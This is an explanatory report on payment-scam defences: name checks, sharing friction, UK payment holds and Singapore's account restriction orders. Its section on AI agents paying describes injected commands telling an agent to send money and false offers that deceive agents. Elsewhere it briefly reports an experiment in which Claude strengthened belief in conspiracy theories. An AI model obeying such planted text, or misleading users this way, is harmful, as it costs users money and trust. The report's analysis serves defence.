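
### Checking the payee's name

A name check gives the payer a new fact instead of advice. If a criminal breaks into a builder's email account and changes the bank details on an invoice, then before the customer pays, the app shows her that the account belongs to somebody else. She does not have to notice anything odd about the email.

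Redirected invoices are uncommon but expensive. In the 2020 UK Finance data that Akesson and colleagues reproduce, invoice and mandate scams made up 9% of APP cases and 35% of losses, with an average loss of about £16,000. Purchase scams, which a name check rarely catches, made up 64% of cases but only 13% of losses.

Name checks also miss some cases of impersonation. Criminals often receive money through mule accounts, which are genuine accounts held in the real names of people who let others use them, sometimes for a fee. If Doreen's caller had said that bail money goes through the court's payments officer, Sarah Whitcombe, and the mule's name was Sarah Whitcombe, the app would have reported a match. That might have reassured her just as she was deciding whether to pay. A match only shows that the account belongs to the person named, not that the person is honest or works for a court.

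UK data are consistent with name checks working. The large banks introduced them in 2020, and redirection fell from over half of APP losses that year to just under a quarter in 2025. But the banks also changed their warnings and fraud detection over the same period, and redirection's share could also have fallen because other kinds of fraud grew. Neither of the Open Banking experiments compared apps with and without a name check, so they cannot isolate its effect.

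The second of those experiments tested where the check should go. Its 1,478 participants started each payment in a separate payment app and then approved it in their bank's app. When the bank's app showed both the name check and the scam warning, 20% made the fraudulent payment. When the payment app showed both, 21% did, which is not a significant difference. When the payment app showed the name check and the bank's app showed the warning, 26% did. Perhaps people who saw the name check in the first app thought the checking was over. Open Banking had recruited only about half the planned participants by then and advised caution about the result.

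Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar name check since October 2025, so there has been little time to measure its effect on fraud. Older European evidence mostly concerns a different kind of check. A 2025 report by the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority, cited by the OECD, found that payments with strong customer authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone, were less susceptible to fraud. Doreen would have passed those checks easily, because they verify the payer's identity.

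### When an AI agent makes the payment

All of these checks are designed for a person looking at the screen. But an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as booking flights for a user, may choose the payee, fill in the details and answer the bank's questions itself. A scammer then has to fool the agent, and the user may never see the false claim.

Much of the work on protecting agents focuses on detecting hidden commands, such as a line on a web page telling the agent to ignore its instructions and send money. Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that an attacker can lie instead. His example is a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest flight has a good reason to buy there if it believes the promise. A filter that searches for hidden commands will find none, because the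 page contains only a false offer.

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models as research agents. In 60 fictional cases, each model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. Without protection, the models passed on 62% to 98% of the documents. This fell to 3% to 77% when they also received a fact-check, and to 0% to 50% when they received a warning about the source instead. With both, 18 of the 19 models passed on 10% or fewer.

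On this evidence, AI agents might respond to warnings much better than people do. An agent has no relatives to fear for, and it can read the whole warning every time. But Schlichtkrull measured what the agents included in a summary, not what they paid for. He also scored the models only on misleading documents, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The cases were fictional, so the models did not have to find evidence against a claim on the real internet, where a scammer can plant pages that support it. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested and may be harder to fool.

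Schlichtkrull proposes that agents work like fact-checkers. Before a payment, an agent would decide which claims are important enough to check, look for outside evidence, investigate the source, reach a decision and explain it to the user. This takes time and computing power, so it makes more sense for a £6,000 transfer to a new payee than for a £4 coffee.

Without such checks, a deceived agent could get through the bank's questions with honest answers. If the bank asked what the payment was for, the agent would say airline tickets, because that is what it believes it is buying. It could also truthfully say that nobody had phoned it or told it to keep a secret. The payment would also pass the name check if the agent had copied the name and account number from the scammer's website.

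The user could still approve the payment, but she would probably judge it from the agent's summary, which may repeat the false claim. A bank could reduce this problem by contacting her directly and showing her the account holder's name, the amount and whether she has ever paid that account before. She would then have at least some information that did not come through the agent. But if the bank did this for every small purchase, she would soon approve them without looking.

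## Slowing the sharing of false claims

Rumours spread when people pass them on, so a platform can slow them by gating reposts. Reposting usually takes one tap. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue in *The case against efficiency* that platforms favour this kind of efficiency because it brings in engagement and advertising revenue. They argue for friction, meaning design choices that deliberately slow users down.

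Friction does not require knowing which posts are false, so it suits encrypted apps, where the company cannot read the messages, and large networks, where fact-checkers cannot keep up. Hause Lin, who worked on the largest trial of such a design, told the health research journal JMIR that people will always produce content nobody could have anticipated. But friction also slows true posts, so a good design has to reduce false sharing by more than true sharing.

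| Design | What the user meets | Can the user still share? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | A reminder to think about accuracy, sometimes as an advert in the feed | Yes |
| Explanation request | A question about how they know the headline is true or false | Yes, after answering |
| Read-first prompt | A pop-up suggesting that they open the article first | Yes |
| Forwarding limit | A cap on how many chats can receive a message at once | Only up to the cap |

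### How a small cut can stop a cascade

Suppose 100 people share a false post, and each share leads on average to 1.2 further shares. The tenth round of further sharing then has about 619 shares. If a gate stops 20% of further shares, each share leads on average to 0.96 more (1.2 × 0.8). The tenth round then has about 66 shares, and the cascade dies out after about 2,500 in total.

Now suppose each share leads to 2.0 more. The gate's same 20% cut lowers that to 1.6, so the post keeps spreading, but the tenth round has about 11,000 shares instead of 102,400.

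If each share leads to R more on average, a gate has to stop more than 1 − 1/R of all shares to end the cascade. This threshold is about 17% when R is 1.2 and 50% when R is 2.0. Real posts also run out of new people to reach, so none keeps spreading at the same rate forever.

### Reminding people about accuracy

An accuracy prompt targets people who share headlines without thinking about whether they are true. It may, for example, ask them to rate the accuracy of one headline or tell them that most people value accuracy.

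In survey experiments, accuracy prompts typically reduce people's stated intention to share false claims by 9% to 10%. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports an experiment that researchers at Meta ran in early 2023 with 33 million Facebook users in the United States. For half of them, accuracy prompts replaced an average of 3.2 adverts over three weeks. In the hour after the first prompt, 1.8% fewer users shared any misinformation than in the control group. Among users who had shared some in the previous week, the reduction was 2.6%. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect.

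A separate academic team tried more frequent prompts on Twitter, now X. They bought adverts that showed users about three prompts a day for at least eight days, using 50 different videos so that users would not learn to ignore them. Three of their experiments targeted 75,763 active users who had recently shared dubious material. The users assigned to see prompts shared 3.7% less low-quality content. Only about 60% of them saw any adverts, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect showed no sign of fading during the campaigns. A fourth experiment, on less active users who had not recently shared such material, found no significant effect.

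Accuracy prompts seem to reduce false sharing more than true sharing. On Facebook, the number of misinformation posts fell by 2.9% and the number of other posts by 0.6%, which could be chance. The Twitter results were similar, at 3.7% and 0.4%, but the proportion of users' tweets that were low quality did not change significantly. The Twitter team judged most posts by the website they linked to, and in one experiment counted hashtags from a Canadian protest, so some of the "low-quality" posts may have been true.

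Effects of this size would rarely stop a cascade. Suppose each share of a post leads to 1.2 further shares. If everyone who might pass it on saw regular prompts that cut sharing by 6.3%, that number would fall to 1.12. The post would keep spreading, although after ten rounds it would have about half as many shares as without the prompts. Lin and Pennycook expect pop-ups to work better than adverts, which people can scroll past.

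The overview *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) notes that some researchers have disputed the survey results. One disagreement was about whether prompts work on American conservatives. Martel, Rathje and colleagues brought the two sides together in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, which reanalysed 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. They analysed the data in 70 ways, and in every one the prompts improved sharing discernment (how much more willing people are to share true news than false news). This is good evidence that the effect exists, but the experiments measured only what people said they would share.

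A more serious weakness is that accuracy prompts only help with claims people already find doubtful. Someone who thinks about accuracy and concludes that a false story is true will still share it. If AI makes false stories more convincing, the prompts should become less effective, even though they appear at or near the point of action.

### Asking people to explain or reconsider

Fazio (2020), in *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*, tested a more demanding interruption. In an online experiment, 501 Americans rated how likely they would be to share 24 political headlines, half of them false. Before rating each headline, some had to explain how they knew it was true or false.

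On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating for false headlines was 2.11 without the question and 1.79 with it. For true headlines, it was 2.17 without the question and 2.20 with it. So the question reduced people's stated willingness to share false headlines, but not true ones. It worked about half as well on false headlines that participants had seen earlier in the experiment, which is a problem if a rumour has been going around for days.

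The experiment cannot show whether the difference came from the extra time, the reasoning or the implied message that accuracy matters. Participants also knew that some headlines were false, and most were not keen to share any of them. A platform that required an explanation for every repost would probably drop the requirement because it annoyed users.

Facebook has tested an easier version with users sharing real links. *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks* (Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues, 2022) describes a screen that appeared when users tried to share a link mentioning COVID-19. The screen gave some information about the website, linked to Facebook's COVID-19 page and let users continue or go back.

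Users cancelled 46% of these shares. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases and otherwise clicked outside the screen. The paper does not report how often people abandon shares without the screen. Among users who saw it at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first and tenth times but levelled off by about the fifth, so some of the effect persisted after users got used to the screen.

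Users in the group with the screen viewed 5.25% fewer posts that fact-checkers had confirmed as misinformation, while their total views fell by 0.44%. For health links, the reductions were 12.90% and 1.53%. This suggests the screen reduced views of false posts much more than views of true ones. But if false health posts were more likely than true ones to mention COVID-19, the screen would have appeared on a larger share of them, which could explain part of the gap. The test measured what these users saw in their own feeds, and the researchers expected a bigger effect on the people those users would have shared posts with.

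The wording of the interruption may also matter. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested nudges that interrupted participants after they had chosen to share disinformation. After an existing type of nudge, 77.9% still shared it, compared with 69.8% after a nudge that encouraged them to take another perspective and 66.3% after one that distracted them. Some participants might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked them twice.

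### Asking people to open the article

In June 2020, Twitter began asking some users who were about to retweet an article they had not clicked on whether they wanted to open it first. The company hoped to discourage misinformation and encourage more thoughtful conversation, according to *Read before you RT* (Wagner, 2020). A Consumer Reports journalist who had read only the headline of a story about COVID-19 deaths felt "shamed into going back and reading the piece".

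Twitter published its own figures after three months, which Social Media Today reported. People opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt, and the number opening an article before retweeting it rose by 33%. Some then decided not to retweet. Twitter did not say how many people opened articles before the prompt was introduced, so the absolute increase is unclear.

The company also did not separate true articles from false ones, so its figures cannot show whether sharing of false articles fell more than sharing of true ones. The prompt should help most when a headline exaggerates an accurate article, because a reader who opens the article can notice the mismatch. If the whole article is false, reading it may only make the story more convincing, and AI can write a detailed article to support almost any headline. The prompt does nothing about false claims in pictures or in posts without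 a link.

### Limiting how far a message can travel

A forwarding limit restricts sharing without requiring the user to think. WhatsApp, an encrypted messaging app, originally let people forward a message to as many as 256 chats at once. It cut this to 20 in July 2018 and to five in January 2019 (The Jakarta Post, 2020). In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times.

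WhatsApp said that the five-chat limit had reduced forwarding by 25%. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports that, according to the company, highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within two weeks of the one-chat limit. This is much larger than the effect of any prompt, but because the messages are encrypted, WhatsApp could not say how many of the missing forwards were false. Gadgets 360 points out that users could also get round the limit by copying and pasting the text into other chats, so some of the messages may still have spread.

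de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the earlier limits using data from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia. Compared with the original limit of 256 chats, a limit of five slowed a message by up to two orders of magnitude, or roughly a hundredfold. It did not stop the most viral messages from reaching the whole network. Even a single forward can reach a large group, where every member can forward the message again.

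Slowing a message can still be worthwhile. About 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days, so people could lose interest in a rumour if it reached them a day or two late. The delay also gives fact-checkers time to respond.

A cap applies equally to true and false messages, but it could still affect false ones more. Earlier research cited by de Freitas Melo and colleagues found that misinformation on WhatsApp tended to reach more groups and get more shares, so a special limit on highly forwarded messages should catch more of it. Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues (2023), in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media*, describe modelling work in which people alter a message each time they pass it on, so long chains contain more errors and caps on forwarding improve the ratio of true messages to false ones.

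In Jahn and colleagues' own simulation, adding friction by blocking reposts at random reduced sharing but did not improve the average quality of posts. Quality rose only when some users also learned from the interruption to choose better posts. Blocking 10% of reposts was enough, and blocking more brought no further gain because it also stopped users who had learned to choose well from sharing their choices. The researchers suggest giving people short quizzes on a platform's rules before they share. They were still proposing a field test of this idea two years later, in *A perspective on friction interventions to curb the spread of misinformation* (2025).

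### Accounts that never see the prompt

Prompts only reach people who are about to press the share button. An automated account can post through a platform's programming interface, where no pop-up appears. This was a problem before chatbots. De Freitas Melo and colleagues found signs of automated posting in their Indian WhatsApp data, where more than half of the repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one.

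Even a minority of automated accounts can keep a cascade growing despite a prompt. In the earlier example, each share leads to 1.2 more. If programs make a quarter of those further shares, a prompt that stops 20% of human shares reduces the human part from 0.9 to 0.72. The programs still contribute 0.3, so the total is 1.02 and the cascade keeps growing, whereas the same prompt would have ended it without the programs.

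Automated accounts can also keep starting new cascades. If each share leads to an average of 0.96 more, one initial post produces an average of 25 shares, counting itself, before its cascade dies out. A network of accounts that posts the claim 10,000 times would get about 250,000 shares.

AI makes these networks harder to deal with because each account can write in its own style and reply to other users. If a platform shut off its programming interface, an AI agent could operate the app through the screen as a person does. It would then see the prompts, but could click "continue" at once or write a plausible explanation of why the headline is true. Prompts work on people because their attention is limited and most of them would rather not spread falsehoods, whereas a propagandist's software is designed to spread them.

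Hard limits are more robust because they apply to programs as well as people. Twitter, for instance, has capped automated tweeting. But the operator of a network can add accounts. With a limit of five chats per forward, 1,000 accounts can reach 5,000 chats if each forwards a message once. The limit's effectiveness then depends on how hard it is to create accounts and how quickly the platform removes fake ones.

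### Persuasion without a repost

Claims can also spread without reposts. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel writes in City Journal that people spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends or accounts they follow. They spend most of the rest watching strangers' videos chosen by an algorithm. A false video can therefore reach millions of people even if few of them share it. Sharing prompts may still help a little, because recommendation algorithms often use shares to decide which posts to show to more people.

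Platforms can instead change what the algorithm shows. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated both approaches using Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Accuracy prompts reduced retweets by about 0.3 per user per month and had almost no effect on the overlap between the audiences of different politicians and news outlets. Showing posts in chronological order increased that overlap in every simulation where all users received it. The comparison favours the feed change because it applied to all posts, while the prompts affected only posts from untrustworthy sources. The study also measured the structure of the debate rather than the spread of falsehoods.

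The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates recommendation algorithms. It requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and to assess and reduce the risks that their recommendation systems pose to public debate. Pisani and colleagues note that platforms have restricted researchers' access to data and that enforcement of the Act's data-access rules has been slow, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether these measures work.

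Sharing prompts and feed changes don't affect private conversations with a chatbot. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, Claude strengthened people's belief in conspiracy theories but didn't detectably increase their willingness to post in support of them. A gate on sharing would have missed most of that persuasion. Doreen didn't repost anything, and the first action anyone could have gated was her payment.

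## Holding or blocking a payment

The confirmation screens in Doreen's banking app left the decision with her. Her bank could also have held the £6,000 without her agreement or refused to send it, and police in Singapore can freeze almost all of a victim's banking. These gates stop even people who believe everything the scammer has told them. But a hold ends after days or months, and a victim who still believes the story can then pay.

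### How a UK hold works

Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to delay a customer's payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The rule covers sterling transfers within the UK. The Financial Conduct Authority has published guidance on what banks have to do and when.

Suppose Doreen's bank stops her payment at 10:40 on Tuesday because she has never paid this account before and rarely sends more than £200. An unusual payment only justifies looking further, so a member of staff asks the receiving bank about the account. The account was opened nine days ago and has already received money from three other pensioners. Those facts give Doreen's bank grounds for suspicion, which it must establish by the end of Wednesday.

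By the same deadline, the bank must tell Doreen about the delay, explain its reasons and say what it needs from her. It can then hold the payment until the end of the following Monday. The £6,000 stays in her account and can earn interest, but she can't spend it. The bank may use the time only to contact her, or others who can help it decide, such as the police or the receiving bank. If it decides the payment is genuine, it must release the money at once. The regulator also expects that banks will probably need staff who can talk to customers in person or by phone.

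By Monday night the bank has to pay or refuse. Firms asked the regulator what they should do if they were still suspicious by the deadline but had learned nothing new. It replied that delaying a payment does not change the conditions under which a bank can refuse it. If the bank has not reached Doreen, it therefore faces much the same decision on Monday as it did on Tuesday.

If the payment was genuine, the bank must cover any interest or charges that the delay directly caused, such as a fee for paying a bill late. It does not have to cover wider losses, such as profit from a missed investment.

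### How long a hold needs to last

A hold works best when something is likely to expose the scam before the hold ends. When Doreen sent the money, Callum was asleep in Florida, where it was 5:40 in the morning. His mother could probably have reached him once he woke, by mid-afternoon in Leeds. The noon deadline would also have passed by then, and the caller would have needed a new story to explain why the court still wanted the money.

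Other scams take longer to fall apart. The times in this table are rough.

| Scam | What often exposes it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency call | The relative answers the phone | Hours |
| Redirected invoice | The real supplier asks why nobody has paid | Days or weeks |
| Fake investment | The victim can't withdraw a large sum | Weeks or months |
| Fake pre-order | The goods don't arrive | Months |
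| Romance scam | The victim accepts that the partner is a fraud | Months or years |

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes a wave of scams in which people pay in advance for Pokémon cards that the seller promises to deliver months later. A four-day hold on these payments would end long before buyers had reason to complain, so payment on delivery would protect them better.

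Banks can sometimes expose a scam sooner by arranging a test themselves. Staff could ring the supplier on a number from an old invoice, or ask an investor to withdraw a large sum before sending more. A small withdrawal would prove little because, according to the police, some fake investments pay small returns at first.

Romance scams are the hardest to address within a fixed hold period. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, a speech by one of Singapore's home affairs ministers, Sun (2025) described a 64-year-old woman who met a man online. He said he was working on an offshore oil rig and would marry her when the project ended. Over about two years she sent him around S$400,000 for equipment and wages, although her family and the police told her it was a scam. The police convinced her only after several attempts. A four-day hold would have allowed time for one of those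 conversations, and the scammer could have kept messaging her throughout.

### Compulsory waits and rights to cancel

A cooling-off period can be a compulsory wait, which delays the deal until the period ends, or a right to cancel, which lets the deal take effect immediately but gives the customer a few days to undo it. A right to cancel is much weaker protection against deception, because the customer has to discover the deception, know about the right and use it in time.

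Few people use these rights even in ordinary sales. Sovern (2014), in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, reported a survey of American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors, that must give buyers three days to cancel. Of the 155 that said they gave customers written notice of this right, 35% said buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29% said fewer than 1% did. The figures rely on what sellers remembered, and only about a tenth of the businesses contacted agreed to answer.

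Customers seemed more likely to cancel when sellers told them aloud that they could. Among sellers who only gave the written notice, 53% said nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right to cancel in conversation. The two groups of sellers may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that a bank should phone a customer about a suspicious payment rather than rely on a message in the app.

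A right to cancel may be useful even if few people use it. Sovern said in a Marketplace interview, *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), that sellers might be offering better deals because customers can back out. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria*, an Australian study, found that buyers of homes in retirement villages rarely used the right because those with doubts usually withdrew before signing.

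Neither explanation is much help to a fraud victim. A thief who has already moved the money has no reason to improve his offer, and the victim does not doubt the story until it proves false. The right to cancel can expire too soon to help. In a 1981 survey that Sovern describes, 82% of people who had bought from door-to-door sellers or in similar ways did not receive the goods until after their three days to cancel had ended. None of them had used the right.

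### American laws that let firms delay payments

In 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association, a group of US state regulators, approved a model law against the financial abuse of older people. In states that adopt it, brokers and investment advisers who suspect abuse can speak to a trusted contact about the client, which privacy laws had made difficult. They can also delay a withdrawal for up to 15 to 25 days while they investigate. The law does not require them to do either.

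Thirty states had laws of this kind by 2020. States adopted them at different times, which let Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, compare what happened in a state after its law took effect with what happened over the same months in states without one.

Their first measure was the number of suspected cases that financial firms reported to the US Treasury. The average county had 1.3 a month, and the laws reduced this by 0.186, or about 14%. The effect grew from 9% of the average after one year to 23% after two. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse*, a summary of the later journal version, puts the overall reduction at 15%.

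Reports can fall even if abuse does not. An adviser who rings a client's daughter and learns that a large withdrawal is for a new roof, for example, no longer has anything to report. Carlin and colleagues therefore also looked at financial crimes that local police reported to the FBI, comparing victims aged 65 and over with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state. Relative to the younger group, crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% of their average level after one year and 7.2% after two. The fall was larger for crimes with bigger losses, which are more likely to involve a broker or adviser.

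This is good evidence that the laws as a whole reduced abuse, but much weaker evidence that holds did. States introduced the delays and the trusted contacts together, so the study cannot separate their effects. An Alabama official told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there are handled by reaching a trusted contact. Some of the benefit may also come from deterrence. For example, a son might decide not to take his mother's money after learning that her adviser could phone his sister.

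The study also provides little evidence about strangers who phone from abroad. The reports from banks and brokers mostly concerned theft by relatives and caregivers. Overseas scams appeared mainly in reports from money-service firms, such as money-transfer companies. Those reports did not fall, which is unsurprising because most of the laws gave these firms no new powers. The study therefore can't show whether a delay would have helped someone like Doreen.

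A national industry rule has let brokers across the United States place temporary holds since 2018. About half of states let banks delay payments when they suspect abuse of an older customer, according to a March 2025 count by the American Bankers Association Foundation cited in *Newly enacted North Carolina law seeks to encourage proactive efforts*, a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. North Carolina has since given its banks this power. A bank there must end the delay early if it decides that exploitation is unlikely or if a court orders it to release the money.

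According to the Congressional Research Service's *Elder Financial Exploitation*, about half of states also require financial institutions to report suspected abuse to the police or to adult protective services, the agencies that look after vulnerable adults. A report alone does not stop a payment. Carlin and colleagues note that brokers had to report suspicious withdrawals even before they were allowed to delay them, and that victims often lost the money while the authorities investigated.

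### Singapore's restriction orders

In most scams in Singapore, as in APP fraud, victims send the money themselves. Sun said that such transfers made up 86% of reported scams and 94% of losses in the first nine months of 2024. The police and banks had no legal power to stop a victim who insisted on paying. In one case, a 33-year-old man had put S$200,000 into a fake investment that an online girlfriend recommended. He tried to borrow more from his parents even after banks and the police had spoken to him.

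The Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict a person's accounts if the police have reason to believe that the person will give money to a scammer and judge that an order is necessary to protect that person. The order is meant as a last resort. For example, the police may decide that it is unnecessary if the victim agrees to let a trusted brother watch over the money through a joint account.

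An order stops transfers, cash withdrawals and borrowing at the country's seven largest retail banks, and the police can add other banks. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it five times, to a maximum of 180 days. It must then lapse, even if the victim still intends to pay the scammer. People under an order can ask the police for money to live on and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final.

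The government expected the police to issue five to ten orders a month, but they have issued far fewer. The Ministry of Home Affairs counted 12 by 15 February 2026 (*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026), and the Singapore Police Force counted 18 by the end of June, an average of one and a half a month. The totals are compatible with two explanations. The threat of an order may persuade some victims to cooperate, or officers may be reluctant to use such a strong power.

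Three of the first 12 orders had ended by mid-February. The police lifted one because they no longer thought the person was at risk, and the other two reached the 180-day limit. Three cases are too few to calculate a success rate, and nobody had managed to convince these people by other means. Still, the two orders that ran their full length show that six months can be too short.

The orders are also disruptive. Ten of the 12 people asked for money for daily expenses, and the police approved all ten requests. Automatic bill payments also stop. A member of parliament asked whether banks could instead limit the size of transactions or let regular bills through. The Ministry of Home Affairs replied that banks would need to change their systems significantly, and that it had decided not to prioritise this.

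The first person to receive an order was a 75-year-old woman who thought she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Mothership's *S'pore woman, 75, thought she was speaking to Elon Musk, transferred S$600,000* (2026) reports that the scammer used AI to appear as Musk on video calls, and that she paid him for three to four years. She had also planned to sell her S$2 million flat. In April 2025, her attempt to transfer S$67,000 raised an alarm at her bank, which led the police to contact her family. The police restricted her accounts on 10 July.

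Even with every extension, that order would have run out in early January 2026. While it lasted, it protected what remained of the family's money. In late March, the woman's daughters said that their mother still didn't believe she had been scammed, but one called the order "the best thing that has ever happened to our family" and said that without it, her father might not have been able to have heart surgery.

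### Text alerts to victims

Singapore's police also work with banks to find people who seem to be in the middle of a scam and text them alerts. The alerts are a form of belief correction, since the recipient can ignore them and pay. They reach far more people than restriction orders do. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, over 32,800 messages went to more than 26,000 victims that year and averted more than S$267.5 million in potential losses.

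The police's estimate works out at about S$10,300 for each person alerted, which is plausible because the average scam reported in 2025 cost the victim about S$24,500. But the police do not explain how they reached the estimate, and they had no control group, so nobody knows how much these people would have lost without the text message. Some would have seen through the scam anyway, and others may have ignored the message and paid.

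The same problem affects the figures for 2026. In the first half of the year, the police sent over 11,700 messages to more than 9,180 victims and estimated that this averted over S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per victim. The police could test the alerts without leaving anyone out for long. On days when they find more victims than they can contact, they could choose at random whom to text first, then compare how much those victims and the ones still waiting sent to scammers before the second group was texted.

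### Coaching

A hold gives the bank time to ask questions, but the scammer may already have told the customer how to answer. He can tell Doreen that the bank will ask what the payment is for, and that she should say it is for a new kitchen because the court has ordered everyone to keep the case secret. He can add that bank staff always call these payments scams, so when the bank warns her, he looks better informed.

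Some scams build this coaching into the story. In the most common form of official impersonation in Singapore, the first caller claims to be from a bank, a phone company or an insurer and asks about a suspicious transaction. He then passes the victim to a fake official, who accuses her of money laundering and tells her to move her savings to a "safety account". A victim who believes this has a reason to hide the payment, and may mistake a real bank's questions for part of the investigation. These scams cost victims S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026.

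UK rules on notifying customers require the bank to explain its suspicions to Doreen, and she may repeat them to the caller, who can prepare a reply. If he uses AI, it could listen to her conversation with the bank and suggest answers as she speaks.

Staff therefore need evidence that does not come from the victim. The receiving bank may know that the payee's account is new or that others have complained about it. The Financial Conduct Authority encourages banks to exchange such information, but firms told it that they had no legal framework or shared system for doing so at the moment a customer orders a payment. In a Singaporean trial, the police gave banks details of accounts linked to scams. For every account on the list, the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

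Singapore's authorities also restrict money mules, the people who receive the money, and had restricted 1,423 of them by June 2026. A law passed in September lets the police ask banks and phone companies to restrict or disable suspected mules' accounts, according to AsiaOne's *Bank account holders restricted for suspected scam mule activities not prevented from* (2026). A scammer can't get round a block on the receiving account by coaching the victim, but can switch to another mule.

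### Small payments and gold bars

Many bank checks look for large or unusual transfers, so a scammer can ask for smaller ones. The woman who thought she was helping Musk usually sent between S$1,000 and S$5,000 at a time, to various accounts. At that size it would take at least 120 transfers to reach S$600,000. The scammer may have been avoiding the bank's attention, or just asking for amounts she would agree to.

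Banks can deal with a series of smaller payments by adding up what a customer sends to new payees over weeks or months. When they hold the latest payment, they can also ask about the earlier ones. Since October 2025, Singapore's main retail banks have instead blocked or held transfers that drain large sums from accounts with high balances. That would catch a customer emptying her savings in an afternoon, but it might miss one sending S$3,000 every week.

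Scammers can also avoid transfers. The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* reports at least 131 cases in 2025 in which victims bought gold bars and handed them over, supposedly for an investigation or an investment. The police think scammers are turning to gold to get round tighter bank checks. Such displacement is plausible, but the gold cases made up only about 0.4% of the year's 37,308 scams. In 2026 the police still saw victims handing over cash, gold and luxury watches.

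Most of the checks a bank makes on a payee miss scams in which the victim buys gold. The money goes to a real dealer whose name matches the account, and the dealer delivers what the customer ordered. The theft happens later, when the victim gives the bars to a courier. Staff at the bank or the dealer can still ask why a retired customer suddenly wants S$80,000 of gold. The police are therefore training staff at banks and precious metals dealers to recognise these cases.

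Restriction orders make it harder to buy gold because they freeze the money that would pay for it. However, when parliament passed the law, the orders did not cover cryptocurrency exchanges, money-transfer firms or e-wallets. Sun acknowledged that scammers might move to these and said the government would consider including them later. The orders don't apply to relatives' accounts either, and the woman in the Musk case had tried to use her family's accounts as well as her own.

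### Why staff still have to break the spell

Victims can get round a hold in many ways, so the money is safe only once they stop wanting to send it. This is why the UK regulator lets banks use a hold to talk customers out of paying by another route, and why Sun described restriction orders as a way to give the police more time.

The person who changes a victim's mind is often someone she already trusts. American firms can tell a client's trusted contact that the client may be the target of a scam, and suggest that the two of them talk. Singapore's police may bring in relatives, friends or a counsellor. Doreen's bank could have asked her to ring Callum's mother before it released the payment. She might have refused, because the caller had told her not to tell Callum's mother about the accident. Staff could then have asked her why a lawyer would want to hide an accident from a teenager's family.

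Petir's *A guide to the new Protection from Scams Bill*, an article in the magazine of Singapore's ruling party, suggests that scammers may also give up because it is unprofitable to keep working on someone who can't send money for months. That makes sense if a person has to write every message. A scammer using an AI that can keep hundreds of friendly chats going for very little money would have less reason to give up before day 180.

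None of this evidence separates the effect of waiting from the effect of talking. A trial could hold all suspicious payments for the same length of time and randomly assign customers to a text message, a call from trained staff or a call that also includes a relative. It would need to measure how much money each group lost by any route over the next few months, since a customer who gives up on one transfer may make another the following week.

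### The right to spend one's own money

Some people object that adults should be free to spend their money as they choose, even foolishly. When Singapore's parliament debated restriction orders, the opposition politician Hazel Poa suggested letting people opt out for this reason. About 90% of respondents to the government's consultation supported the plan, but a minority called it intrusive. Sun replied that the orders are temporary, and that if someone goes on paying scammers after the maximum period, "the responsibility must lie with the individual". She also pointed out that families, and sometimes the state, have to support people who lose everything.

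A better reply is that consent won by deceit is defective. Doreen agreed to pay her grandson's bail, not to give £6,000 to a thief, so a bank that stops the payment is not overriding her choice. John Stuart Mill, a prominent defender of individual liberty, discussed a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought an officer may pull back a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river.

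Mill added that where the harm is only a risk, the officer should usually warn the man and let him decide. This makes a short hold easier to defend than a long order. Thieves can move money on within half an hour, and a hold gives time to warn Doreen properly. People under restriction orders, by contrast, have already had many warnings. The police can answer that someone who disbelieves a warning still doesn't know what she is paying for. But they are then putting their view of the facts above hers, and they will sometimes be wrong. In Singapore, the police issue the orders and the head of the police hears the appeals, which is a weakness of the system.

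The argument from deceit justifies stopping payments to the scammer, but a restriction order also blocks legitimate spending and freezes joint accounts, whose other holder may not have been deceived. The argument also doesn't settle what to do about someone who half knows the truth and pays because she values the companionship. In the Musk case, doctors diagnosed the woman with psychosis in late 2025, which raises the separate question of whether she was able to make the decision.

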